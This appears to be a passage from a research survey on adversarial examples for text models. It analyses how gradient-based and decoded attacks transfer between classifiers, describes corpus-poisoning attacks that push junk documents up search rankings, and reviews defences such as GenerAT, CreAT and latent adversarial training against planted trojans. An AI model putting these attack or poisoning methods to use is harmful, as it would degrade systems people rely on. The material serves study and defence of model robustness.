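The attack loses very little effectiveness when transferred between models of the same architecture. When transferred between BERT and BiDAF, it does slightly less damage than AddSent, an older attack that adds a hand-built distracting sentence without using gradients. T3's starting sentence here is also a distractor, made by turning the question into a statement with an invented answer. The cross-architecture effect may therefore come mostly from this sentence rather than the perturbation. Testing the victim model with the unperturbed starting sentence would settle this.

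### GBDA: up to a thousand draws per text

Guo and colleagues optimised GBDA's distribution on GPT-2, then drew up to 1,000 sentences per text from it, stopping as soon as the victim model misclassified one. They describe this as a transfer attack, but it relies on querying the victim model.

| Dataset | Victim | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Queries per text | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
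| AG News | BERT | 95.1% | 8.8% | 107 | 0.69 |
| AG News | ALBERT | 94.7% | 7.5% | 84 | 0.68 |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 94.7% | 10.7% | 130 | 0.67 |
| Yelp | BERT | 97.3% | 2.6% | 43 | 0.83 |
| Yelp | ALBERT | 97.5% | 5.9% | 76 | 0.79 |
| IMDB | BERT | 93.0% | 8.5% | 116 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | ALBERT | 93.8% | 13.1% | 157 | 0.87 |
| IMDB | RoBERTa | 95.2% | 17.4% | 205 | 0.87 |
| IMDB | XLNet | 93.8% | 12.1% | 149 | 0.87 |

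The average query counts suggest that most texts need a few dozen draws to fool the victim, while a minority withstand all 1,000. A text that never fools the victim uses all 1,000 draws, so for RoBERTa on IMDB, the 17.4% of texts that resisted would account for 174 of the average 205 queries. That leaves about 38 queries for each remaining text, and the same calculation gives between 10 and 40 for the other rows. The share of texts that succeed on the first draw would be the static transfer rate, but Guo and colleagues don't report it.

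They conclude that the distribution captures failure modes common to many transformers. To support that, it would help to also test 1,000 sentences from a distribution that changes as many words but was made without using gradients. They found that a weaker similarity penalty makes the attack work better on other models. This could be because larger changes exploit more general weaknesses, or because they change the true label of more texts.

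### Search models: Li and Lupart's reconstructed documents

The closest comparison outside classification comes from search engines. Li and Lupart (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, attacked models that rank documents by how close their vectors are to a query's vector. In this kind of attack, the attacker adds useless documents to the collection and tries to get them ranked near the top.

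The attack first trains a decoder that recovers documents from the search model's hidden states with about 99% token accuracy on unfamiliar text. The attack then alters an existing document's hidden states so that they stay close to the original but decode to different words. The aim is for the text to lose its meaning while the model's ranking stays the same, so the decoded documents are often nonsensical. This is roughly the opposite of an attack on a classifier, where the aim is to change the model's decision without changing the text's true label.

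When the method attacked the search model SimLM directly, it succeeded on 98.4% of the queries in one test collection. An attack counted as a success if its document outranked the lowest-ranked relevant document, which is easy when each query has about 95 relevant documents. Random noise succeeded 73.5% of the time. The attack put its document in the top ten for 43.4% of the queries, compared with 2.3% for random noise.

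Li and Lupart then gave the same documents, unchanged, to four other ranking models. On most datasets, these documents fooled the models more often than documents from HotFlip, an attack that replaces tokens using gradients. Li and Lupart suspect that their documents transfer better because they are more predictable to a language model. But a baseline that replaced 30% of a document's tokens at random did best, even though its text was much less predictable.

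Overlap with the original document fits the results better. On that test collection, the BLEU score was 0.35 for the random replacements, 0.09 for the new attack and 0.02 for HotFlip, which matches their general order in the transfer tests. A document that keeps 70% of its tokens may still be relevant, and a good search model should rank relevant documents highly, so this kind of transfer is not evidence of a shared weakness.

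### Shared pretraining

Two classifiers may fail on the same sentence because they share pretrained parts. In the extreme case, both use the same frozen encoder f1 and differ only in f2, so every sentence produces the same hidden state in both. An attacker who knows the encoder can then compute that hidden state exactly and needs to guess only the victim's decision boundary.

Pal and Tople (2020), in *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, studied attackers in this position, with full access to a public model, GloVe or BERT, and a limited number of queries to a classifier built on it. Their attacks on GloVe-based classifiers succeeded 97% of the time on film reviews and 80% on fake news. But one of their attacks on a BERT-based classifier only shortened real news articles, and the classifier then labelled 78% of them fake. A classifier with any encoder could learn from its own training data to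 associate length with fake news. Pal and Tople count both pretraining and biased training data as possible sources of such errors.

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020), by a different group from the one behind T-PGD, gives a better estimate of how much shared embeddings add to transfer. It reports static tests among 63 models with two synonym-swapping attacks, counting only sentences that had fooled the source model. On AG News, classifiers with GloVe embeddings were fooled by 50.3% of the sentences that one of the attacks, PWWS, made on other GloVe classifiers, and by 38.9% of those it made on classifiers whose embeddings started from random values. Sharing GloVe thus adds about 11 percentage points to a rate that is already substantial without it.

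The difference is larger for BERT-type victims. Sentences made on other BERT-type models fooled them 39.6% of the time, compared with only 19.0% for sentences made on LSTMs. But sentences made on BERT-type models also fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, even though LSTMs contain none of BERT's pretrained layers. The results from SAM to BERT and from LSTM to BERT likewise show that transfer doesn't require a common pretrained model.

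Differences in how models split text into tokens reduce transfer more than differences in architecture. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues compared each victim's transfer rate with the rate between two copies of that victim trained from different random starting values. On AG News with PWWS, the rate was on average 28.6 points lower with a different tokenization, 19.7 with a different architecture, 8.5 with different embeddings and 6.6 with a different number of layers.

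They also found that BERT-type models pretrained on more text are harder to fool with sentences made using models pretrained on less. RoBERTa was pretrained on more text than BERT, so T-PGD's static test, which tried sentences made using BERT on RoBERTa, was in the harder direction.

### Shared features of the data

Models trained on the same reviews may also learn the same misleading patterns. Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues (2021) attribute some of these to chance in *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces*. In a limited set of reviews, "definitely" may happen to appear more often in positive ones, while "certainly" does not. Replacing "certainly" with "definitely" then makes a model rate a review as more positive, even though its meaning hasn't changed.

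They estimate how many such words to expect. Suppose V words are equally likely in both classes, each making up a share p of a training set of D words. Call a word spurious if the logarithm of the ratio between its observed frequencies in the two classes exceeds γ. The expected number of spurious words is then at least

V · (1 − Φ(γ/σ)), with σ² = (1/D)(1/p − 1)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Take a million words of training text and 10,000 neutral words that each occur about ten times. If "spurious" means at least twice as common in one class, so that γ = 0.69, the formula gives about 140 words. With ten times as much text and the same p, it gives practically none. These accidents belong to the dataset, so every model trained on it can pick them up.

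Transfer results from Kuleshov and colleagues support this account. They swapped words in Yelp reviews to fool Naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up one learned weight per word and has no hidden layers or pretraining. The same reviews lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 94.70% to 80.76% and a word-based convolutional network's from 94.18% to 79.90%. Random word swaps left the two networks at 94.5% and 94.7%. People classified the adversarial reviews about as well as the originals, so the drop is unlikely to be due to swaps that changed a review's correct label.

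In one experiment, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues used no source model. They counted how often each word occurs with each class in the training data, and replaced words typical of the correct class with synonyms typical of another. By changing up to 30% of the words, without querying any model, they fooled BERT on 45.1% of film reviews and 19.7% of AG News stories. Averaged over all 63 models, the rates were 79.0% and 39.6%.

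The 45.1% is very close to T-PGD's static 45.29%, though the victim models and the number of changed words differ. An attack using only word counts may therefore find many of the weaknesses that one using a gradient finds. But some of the listed replacements are doubtful synonyms. For example, changing "average" to "mediocre" makes a favourable review less favourable.

Triggers made on SST also worked on a model trained on IMDB, and vice versa, so chance correlations in one dataset can't fully explain why they work. The models may have learned associations that hold across film reviews in general, or the tone of the triggers themselves may have affected the models.

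### Sentences whose true label has changed

If an attack produces counterfactuals, sentences whose true label has changed, an accurate victim model will predict the new label, and the test will count this as successful transfer. More accurate victims will do this more reliably.

This could account for much of T-PGD's static result. Human judges agreed with the original label on only 68% of its sentences, compared with 92% of unaltered ones. If the judges misread 8% of all sentences, and every sentence that lost its label had clearly reversed its sentiment, then about 29% of T-PGD's sentences had reversed. RoBERTa, which is 94.2% accurate, would give most of these the new label, which would account for 27 of the 45 percentage points. It would then have been fooled by only about a quarter of the sentences that kept their label.

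The BERT-Attack results don't fit this explanation. The judges agreed with the original label on 48% of its sentences, so by the same reasoning RoBERTa should have "misclassified" about half of them, but it misclassified 11%. Perhaps many of the sentences were garbled rather than reversed in meaning, or the judges saw different sentences from those in the transfer test. In either case, the human ratings can't simply be subtracted from the transfer rate.

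The explanation is also less convincing for T3's targeted attacks, because a one-star review with a sentence of praise added at the start might deserve two or three stars but is unlikely to deserve five.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The most direct way to control for changed labels is to have people label the sentences that fool the second model, without seeing the original labels, and to count only the sentences whose label stays the same. The AdvGLUE benchmark came closest to this, since its annotators saw only examples that had already fooled other models, but its published breakdown doesn't include a separate rate for attacks that use decoded sentences.

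To measure what the perturbation contributes, an experiment would decode each sentence once without a perturbation and once with random noise of the same size, then give each version to the second model once. Yuan and colleagues tried random noise, but only in attacks that used queries. Kuleshov and colleagues included random changes, as did Li and Lupart, but neither study attacked a text classifier through its hidden states.

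To separate the effect of shared pretraining from that of shared training data, a study needs four kinds of victim model, which share the source's pretrained model, its training data, both or neither. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues varied the pretrained embeddings but trained all models for a task on the same data. Song and colleagues varied the dataset and the architecture in separate tests. No study of decoded attacks combined these comparisons with a check of the sentences' labels, so we don't know how much each cause contributes to transfer.

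### Large language models and deployed systems

None of these studies tested finished decoded sentences on a text classifier built from a modern large language model. The closest case is RankLLaMA, a search model built on the language model LLaMA and one of Li and Lupart's four victim models. Their documents fooled RankLLaMA relatively rarely, but the same was true of DPR, a much older search model, so it is hard to attribute RankLLaMA's resistance to the language model.

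None of these experiments is a static test on a deployed classifier either. Guo and colleagues suggest that their method opens a practical way to attack real systems, but they tested only public research models. Song and colleagues state that they attacked no real-world systems. Zhao and colleagues did fool Google Translate in 2017, but they searched with queries, and the target was a translator rather than a classifier.

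The victim models have changed little since. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) cites both T-PGD and GBDA, but its word-replacement attack still targets a convolutional network, an LSTM and BERT. The attack relies on querying the target model, and the paper doesn't test whether the resulting sentences fool other models.

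The explanations above lead to different predictions for newer models. A language model that classifies reviews from a written instruction, without fine-tuning on SST-2, should be less affected by that dataset's accidental word patterns. But if a sentence's sentiment has really changed, the model's answer would change too, and a test without human labels would count this as successful transfer.

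## Training experiments: whether the decoded sentences improve models

Developers can use adversarial sentences to improve a classifier as well as to attack it. In a method called augmentation, they add the sentences to the classifier's training data with the correct labels and hope that it makes fewer mistakes.

Most researchers who run these experiments train the attacked model on its own adversarial sentences. This almost certainly helps somewhat, at least on further sentences from the same attack, because the attack selects sentences that this model gets wrong. A harder test is to train a different model on the sentences, one that played no part in making them. If that model improves too, the sentences must contain something useful that isn't specific to the attacked classifier. None of the studies below includes this harder test with adversarial sentences, though Avitan and colleagues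 ran it with counterfactuals.

### Retraining the attacked classifier

Ren and colleagues retrained TextCNN, the classifier they had trained their generator to fool. They added 4,000 adversarial reviews, generated from scratch, to about 8,000 real reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, and held back another 1,000 adversarial reviews for testing. For IMDB, they added 8,000 and held back 2,000. TextCNN's accuracy on the held-back reviews rose from 0 to more than 90%, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed about the same.

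TextCNN's score of above 90% on the held-back reviews is suspiciously high. Readers agreed with the requested class for only about 83% of the generated reviews that had fooled TextCNN in the Rotten Tomatoes style, and 78% in the IMDB style. (These shares come from samples of 100 texts, and the generator's settings may have differed.) A classifier that judged reviews as the readers did would therefore score about 83% and 78% on the held-back reviews. To score higher, TextCNN probably had to learn patterns in how the generator writes when asked for a positive or a negative review, and to rely on those patterns even when a review expressed the wrong sentiment.

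Ren and colleagues could have checked this by testing the retrained classifier on adversarial reviews from another attack, such as TextBugger, but they report no such test. They also didn't train a second classifier on the generated reviews.

Their experiment does show one practical advantage of writing reviews from scratch. When the generator rewrites existing reviews, the amount of training data limits how many adversarial ones it can produce. Getting more of them requires giving the adversarial loss more weight, which makes the text less fluent. A generator that starts from random vectors can produce as many as needed while keeping that weight low.

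### GenerAT: new adversarial sentences in every batch

Zhao and Mao (2023), in *Generative Adversarial Training with Perturbed Token Detection for Model Robustness*, also trained a model on its own adversarial sentences, but their method, GenerAT, makes new ones throughout training. It builds on DeBERTa-v3, a later relative of BERT. During DeBERTa-v3's pretraining, a generator filled in masked words while a discriminator learned to spot which words the generator had replaced. GenerAT turns the discriminator into the classifier and uses the generator as the decoder. The two share one embedding layer.

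For each batch of training sentences, the method goes through these steps:

1. The classifier reads a sentence, such as "I enjoy this funny film", and the method computes a perturbation η of its embeddings with a single FGSM step.
2. The method masks some words at random, for example "enjoy", "funny" and "film".
3. The generator receives the embeddings of the masked sentence plus η and predicts the missing words. Because of the shared embedding layer, a perturbation computed on the classifier also affects the generator's choice of words. The result might be "I like this funny movie".
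4. The classifier reads both sentences, and the method updates its parameters.

The loss for the last step is

L = L_task + 1.5 · L_PTD + 4 · L_SKL

L_task is the ordinary classification loss on the original sentence. L_PTD, the loss for perturbed token detection, is low when the classifier correctly marks each word of the new sentence as original or replaced. In the example, "like" and "movie" are replacements, while "funny" counts as original because the generator happened to put it back. L_SKL measures how much the predictions for the two sentences differ, so minimising it trains the classifier to make similar predictions for both.

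GenerAT doesn't check whether each new sentence fools the classifier, so it is unknown how many of its training sentences are adversarial. It also doesn't filter out sentences whose meaning has changed. Zhao and Mao omitted this filter for efficiency and because they found that automatic similarity scores need a different threshold for each dataset.

#### How much comes from the base model

Zhao and Mao measured accuracy on the development set of AdvGLUE, a benchmark of adversarial examples that human annotators had validated. This is a stronger test than Ren and colleagues' because the examples come from other attacks. The table shows averages over five tasks.

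| Model | Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8% |
| BERT-large | Match-Tuning, the best rival fine-tuning method | 45.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | ordinary fine-tuning | 66.9% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | generated sentences, no token detection | 71.1% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | token detection, no gradient-guided attack | 73.7% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | GenerAT | 80.1% |
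| DeBERTa-v3-xsmall | GenerAT | 56.5% |

Zhao and Mao conclude that perturbing embeddings without producing words is a poor way to train text models, because GenerAT scores 80.1% and Match-Tuning 45.7%. But Match-Tuning ran on BERT-large and GenerAT on DeBERTa-v3-large, which scores 66.9% with no special training. The difference in base model therefore accounts for about 21 of the 34 percentage points, and GenerAT for about 13. The smallest DeBERTa-v3 scores lower with GenerAT than the large one does without it.

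A gain of 13 points on the same base model is still substantial, but the gradient may not account for much of it. Token detection alone adds 6.8 points, more than the 4.2 that the generated sentences add without it. Together, the two parts add more than the sum of their separate gains. Token detection has the advantage that its labels are always right, since the method knows which words it replaced.

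When Zhao and Mao removed the gradient-guided attack, they also removed L_SKL. They did not include a control run that keeps both extra losses but lets the generator choose words without η. In the random-noise runs for T-PGD, a masked language model's own word choices fooled a classifier fairly often, and such choices might be just as useful for training as gradient-guided ones.

The 80.1% may also be somewhat optimistic, because Zhao and Mao chose the loss weights using one of the AdvGLUE tasks and report the best learning rate for each task. In a separate test, they attacked the trained models with TextFooler. GenerAT's accuracy under attack was 75.6% on IMDB, compared with 54.3% for the best rival, but its lead on AG News was much smaller, at 44.0% to 42.4%. The rivals again used older base models, and Zhao and Mao give no figure for an ordinary DeBERTa-v3.

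### Changing gender in biographies to train a different model

Avitan and colleagues wanted to make a classifier less biased, not harder to fool. Classifiers that predict people's professions from short biographies often learn to rely on gender. If most nurses in the training data are women, the classifier is more likely to misclassify a male nurse. Training on matching biographies with the opposite gender and the same profession should reduce this reliance.

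They encoded each biography with GTR-base, edited the resulting vector and decoded it with a version of Vec2Text that they had trained on biographies. They compared three edits:

- LEACE makes the smallest change after which no linear classifier can tell men's vectors from women's better than by always guessing the more common gender.
- MiMiC moves the vectors of one gender so that their mean and covariance match those of the other.
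- MiMiC+ does the same and then pushes the vectors further along the line between the two averages.

Finally, they trained a classifier built on RoBERTa-base on the original and decoded biographies together. They had not used RoBERTa in the encoding, the edit or the decoding, so this tested whether the sentences were useful to a different model.

#### Whether the gender changed

Annotators read samples of 100 biographies before and after each edit and labeled the subject male, female or unclear. After MiMiC's female-to-male edit, they labeled 82% of the subjects male, up from 3%. After the male-to-female edit, they labeled 86% female, up from 10%. MiMiC+ did slightly better, at 84% and 88%. LEACE is supposed to erase gender rather than change it, but annotators labeled few subjects unclear after its edits. They labeled the subject male in 66% of the biographies that had been about women.

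The outputs of MiMiC and MiMiC+ are therefore mostly counterfactuals, and their value lies in the changed attribute. Suppose a profession has 900 women and 100 men in the training data. If every edit worked, adding one counterfactual per biography would give 1,000 of each. With MiMiC's rates, and counting failed edits as unchanged, the data would contain 1,148 women and 852 men. The share of women would fall from 90% to 57%, so even imperfect edits would remove most of the imbalance.

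#### Effect on accuracy and bias

To measure bias, Avitan and colleagues compared how reliably the classifier recognises each profession in men's and in women's biographies. If it recognises 90% of male surgeons and 75% of female ones, the gap for surgeons is 15 percentage points. They combined the gaps for 28 professions as

gap = √( (1/K) Σ gapₖ² )

where K is the number of professions. Squaring gives large gaps more weight.

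| Training data | Accuracy | F1 | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 86.42% | 79.63 | 14.27 |
| Unedited reconstructions only | 81.52% | 72.08 | 13.69 |
| Originals with gender words removed | 85.33% | 77.75 | 11.22 |
| Originals + LEACE | 86.59% | 81.80 | 12.95 |
| Originals + MiMiC | 86.12% | 80.92 | 12.13 |
| Originals + MiMiC+ | 85.76% | 80.31 | 10.59 |

All three kinds of augmentation reduce the gap, and they lower accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Only MiMiC+ reduces bias more than removing words that indicate gender does, although Avitan and colleagues write that augmentation in general does so. Removing the words is far simpler but lowers accuracy more.

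The second row shows how much the decoder loses. A classifier trained only on unedited reconstructions is about five points less accurate, so the decoded biographies are poor substitutes for the originals, though they may still be useful additions. There is no run with the originals plus their unedited reconstructions. It would have been a useful comparison because augmentation doubles the training set, and a second, loosely paraphrased copy of each biography might raise F1, and even reduce the gap a little, without any change of gender.

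#### What else the edit changes

The training label here is the profession, and the annotators didn't check whether the edits preserved it. In one sample, Dr. Ahn attended medical school and is certified by the American Board of Pediatrics. The male-to-female edit changed the certifying body to the "American Academy of Nurse Practitioners in Pediatrics". In doctors' biographies, the same edit often replaced "Dr." with "Ms". Across the whole set, it made words like "maternal" and "domestic" more frequent, while the female-to-male edit did the same for "developer" and "managers".

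The vectors store gender together with stereotypes about it, so editing one also changes the other. Data meant to reduce bias can therefore contain some of it, which may be why the gap remains above 10 points. The decoder also makes unrelated changes, for example to numbers and places. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) points out that edits to a model's representations are hard to evaluate without pairs of texts that differ only in the edit. The pairs here differ in more than gender, so we can't attribute the whole effect on the classifier to gender.

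### Training on altered vectors without new sentences

In 2016, Miyato and colleagues trained models on perturbed embeddings without decoding them into sentences. Later methods apply the idea to BERT-type models and use the hidden states in more elaborate ways. In all these methods, the model trains on perturbations computed from its own gradients.

*Improving Gradient-based Adversarial Training for Text Classification by Contrastive Learning and Auto-Encoder* (Qiu, Zhang and Zhou, 2021) instead uses a decoder to recover the original words of a perturbed sentence. Its method, reconstruction from adversarial representations (RAR), perturbs the sentence's embeddings and runs them through ALBERT. The model must predict the correct class and recover every original word from the altered hidden states, so a perturbed "good" should remain recognisable as "good". The loss is the classification loss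 plus 0.1 times the reconstruction loss.

On four datasets, RAR was 0.5 to 0.9 points more accurate than FreeLB, an established method that perturbs embeddings without the reconstruction task. When Qiu and colleagues attacked the embeddings with PGD on AG News, the ordinary classifier got 70.2% of stories right at the largest perturbation, compared with 78.0% for FreeLB and 78.6% for RAR. Another of their methods, which trains the model to give a sentence and its perturbed version similar vectors, reached 80.1%, even though perturbations moved its sentence vectors further than they moved RAR's.

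Qiu and colleagues also found that the reconstruction layer could produce adversarial sentences. They attacked a trained RAR model with PGD and read off the words the layer predicted. "The film will play equally well on both the standard and giant screens" became "The film would play more well on all the standard and giant screens", and a separately trained ALBERT changed its prediction from positive to negative. The layer had learned to undo perturbations, so these sentences come from cases where it failed. They suggest using the sentences as extra training data, which would have been close to the harder test described above, but they didn't try it or report how often the sentences fool a model.

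#### CreAT: moving the hidden states

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, noticed that perturbed embeddings often raise the classification loss while barely changing the encoder's hidden states. Training then mostly makes the final classification layer more robust. Their method, CreAT, looks for the perturbation δ, within a fixed length, that maximises

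L(f2(f1(e + δ)), y) − τ · cos( f1(e), f1(e + δ) )

where f1 covers the whole encoder and f2 is the final layer. The second term rewards perturbations that turn the hidden states away from their original direction, and τ sets its weight. The model then trains on the original and the perturbed embeddings in equal parts.

Wu and colleagues applied CreAT during 100,000 steps of additional pretraining and then fine-tuned the models normally. On the AdvGLUE development set, this raised BERT-base's score from 35.4% to 39.1%. The same amount of ordinary extra pretraining raised it only to 36.4%, so most of the gain came from the perturbations. On the benchmark's test set, DeBERTa-large improved from 59.1% to 61.1% overall. Its accuracy rose by 5.6 points on SST-2 but fell by 6.9 points on RTE, a small dataset for the same kind of task as MNLI.

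They also compared CreAT with random perturbations, using BERT-base and ordinary test data, and the direction of the perturbation clearly mattered. On MNLI, accuracy was 84.3% without perturbations, 84.1% with random ones and 85.3% with CreAT. On DREAM, a set of questions about dialogues, the corresponding figures were 63.0%, 63.6% and 66.4%.

#### Latent adversarial training

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, skipped the embeddings and perturbed the hidden states themselves. (Casper and colleagues published the journal version in 2025.) Training minimises the largest loss that an adversary can cause by adding δ to the hidden state h:

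min over the model's parameters of max L(f2(h + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Most altered states don't correspond to any input, which is a problem for decoding them. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage for training, because the adversary can reach states that no known input produces. Training may therefore protect the model against failures that developers haven't found yet.

For text classification, they used DeBERTa-v3-large to detect descriptions of people being injured, and perturbed layer 3 of 24. They tested the model on handwritten adversarial texts and on trojans, which are mislabelled texts they had planted in earlier training data. To compare methods, they plotted performance on ordinary text against robustness and measured the area under the curve of best results. Perturbing hidden states improved this area by 1.1% more than perturbing embeddings for the handwritten attacks,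 and by 1.0% more for the trojans.

These differences are very small, and the method takes more work to set up. Casper and colleagues report that the method is sensitive to the choice of layer and that there is no principled way to choose ε. In tests with a chatbot, some settings made planted trojans harder to remove. According to *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), a later version aims the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours instead of at any error.

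### Whether decoding is worth the trouble

The strongest argument for skipping the decoder is that the model then trains on exactly the perturbation that raised its loss. Decoding may undo the error or change the sentence's meaning, for example by turning cyclists into cricketers. Skipping the decoder can also save computation. T-PGD needed 211 queries per sentence in one test, so attacking all 67,349 training sentences of SST-2 once would take about 14 million queries. Qiu and colleagues used two gradient steps per sentence on that dataset.

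The main counterargument, from Zhao and Mao, is that real attackers change words, and a model that tolerates small movements in embedding space may still fail when a whole word changes. A model with a different tokenizer or hidden size can also train on readable sentences, which it can't do with another model's vectors. People can read the sentences, remove any that make no sense and correct the labels.

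The experiments don't show whether training on decoded sentences or on vector perturbations gives better models. On AdvGLUE, GenerAT's generated sentences raised DeBERTa-v3-large's score by 4.2 points when Zhao and Mao left out token detection. CreAT raised BERT-base's score by 3.7 points, including the effect of longer pretraining. These gains come from different base models and slightly different sets of tasks. A fair comparison would train one base model on the same perturbations, once as vectors and once as decoded sentences.

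So far, hardly anyone has taken advantage of the text being readable. GenerAT discards its sentences after each batch without anyone reading them. Ren and colleagues had people read samples, but they don't report removing reviews with the wrong sentiment before training.

### What wrong labels would teach

Suppose an attack changes "The plot is never dull" to "The plot is often dull", and the new sentence is added to the training data labelled as a favourable review. The classifier's changed prediction was correct, but training penalises it, so the classifier learns to ignore the word that reversed the meaning.

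These labeling mistakes do more harm than random ones. Random mistakes push the classifier in different directions and partly cancel out, but the mistakes here all occur where a small edit changed the true label, so they all teach the classifier to ignore such edits. They could also be common. If about 29% of T-PGD's sentences had reversed their sentiment, as one reading of the human ratings suggests, a training set split evenly between real reviews and T-PGD's sentences would have wrong labels on more than 14% of its texts.

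Altering a sentence can make its label wrong in some cases even when most readers would still choose that label. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) treats the true label as a set of probabilities and proves that the share of wrong labels is at least as large as the distance between the true and the assigned probabilities. For example, if 95% of readers would call each review favourable before an attack and 70% would afterwards, keeping the old labels makes at least 25% of them wrong. The result also applies to perturbed vectors, so skipping the decoder doesn't avoid the problem and makes it harder to see.

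Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, measured what happens when a model learns to ignore small edits. They trained BERT on MNLI while randomly replacing words with close neighbours in an embedding space and keeping the labels. Synonym attacks then succeeded 11% of the time instead of 36%, but the model also missed more edits that should have changed its answer. When they replaced one word with its opposite, the share of cases in which the model wrongly kept its old prediction rose from 56% to 63% for BERT and from 56% to 67% for RoBERTa. In one example of this error, a BERT classifier without this training was still 99.5% sure that a statement about employers supported one about employees.

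An ordinary robustness test can't detect this damage, because all its examples keep their labels. A model that ignored every small edit would do very well on it. GenerAT is at particular risk, since L_SKL penalizes differences in predictions even when an edit changes the meaning. In one of its training pairs, both original questions are about what would happen if an astronaut died in space, one "on the ISS" and the other "aboard the International Space Station". The edits change these places to Mars and the "International Flight Station". The questions no longer match, but the loss pushes the classifier to make the same prediction as before. Zhao and Mao tested only on ordinary and adversarial examples, so nobody knows whether GenerAT's models miss more real changes of meaning.

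Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by training on both synonym and antonym edits. Their method pulls the vectors of a sentence and its synonym version together and pushes the vector of the antonym version away. In the better variant, BERT wrongly kept its prediction after 34% of antonym edits, and synonym attacks succeeded 26% of the time. Synonym attacks succeeded more often than after the one-sided training, but both rates were lower than after ordinary training. Decoded sentences whose true label has changed could be used in the same way as the antonym edits, if someone identifies them first.
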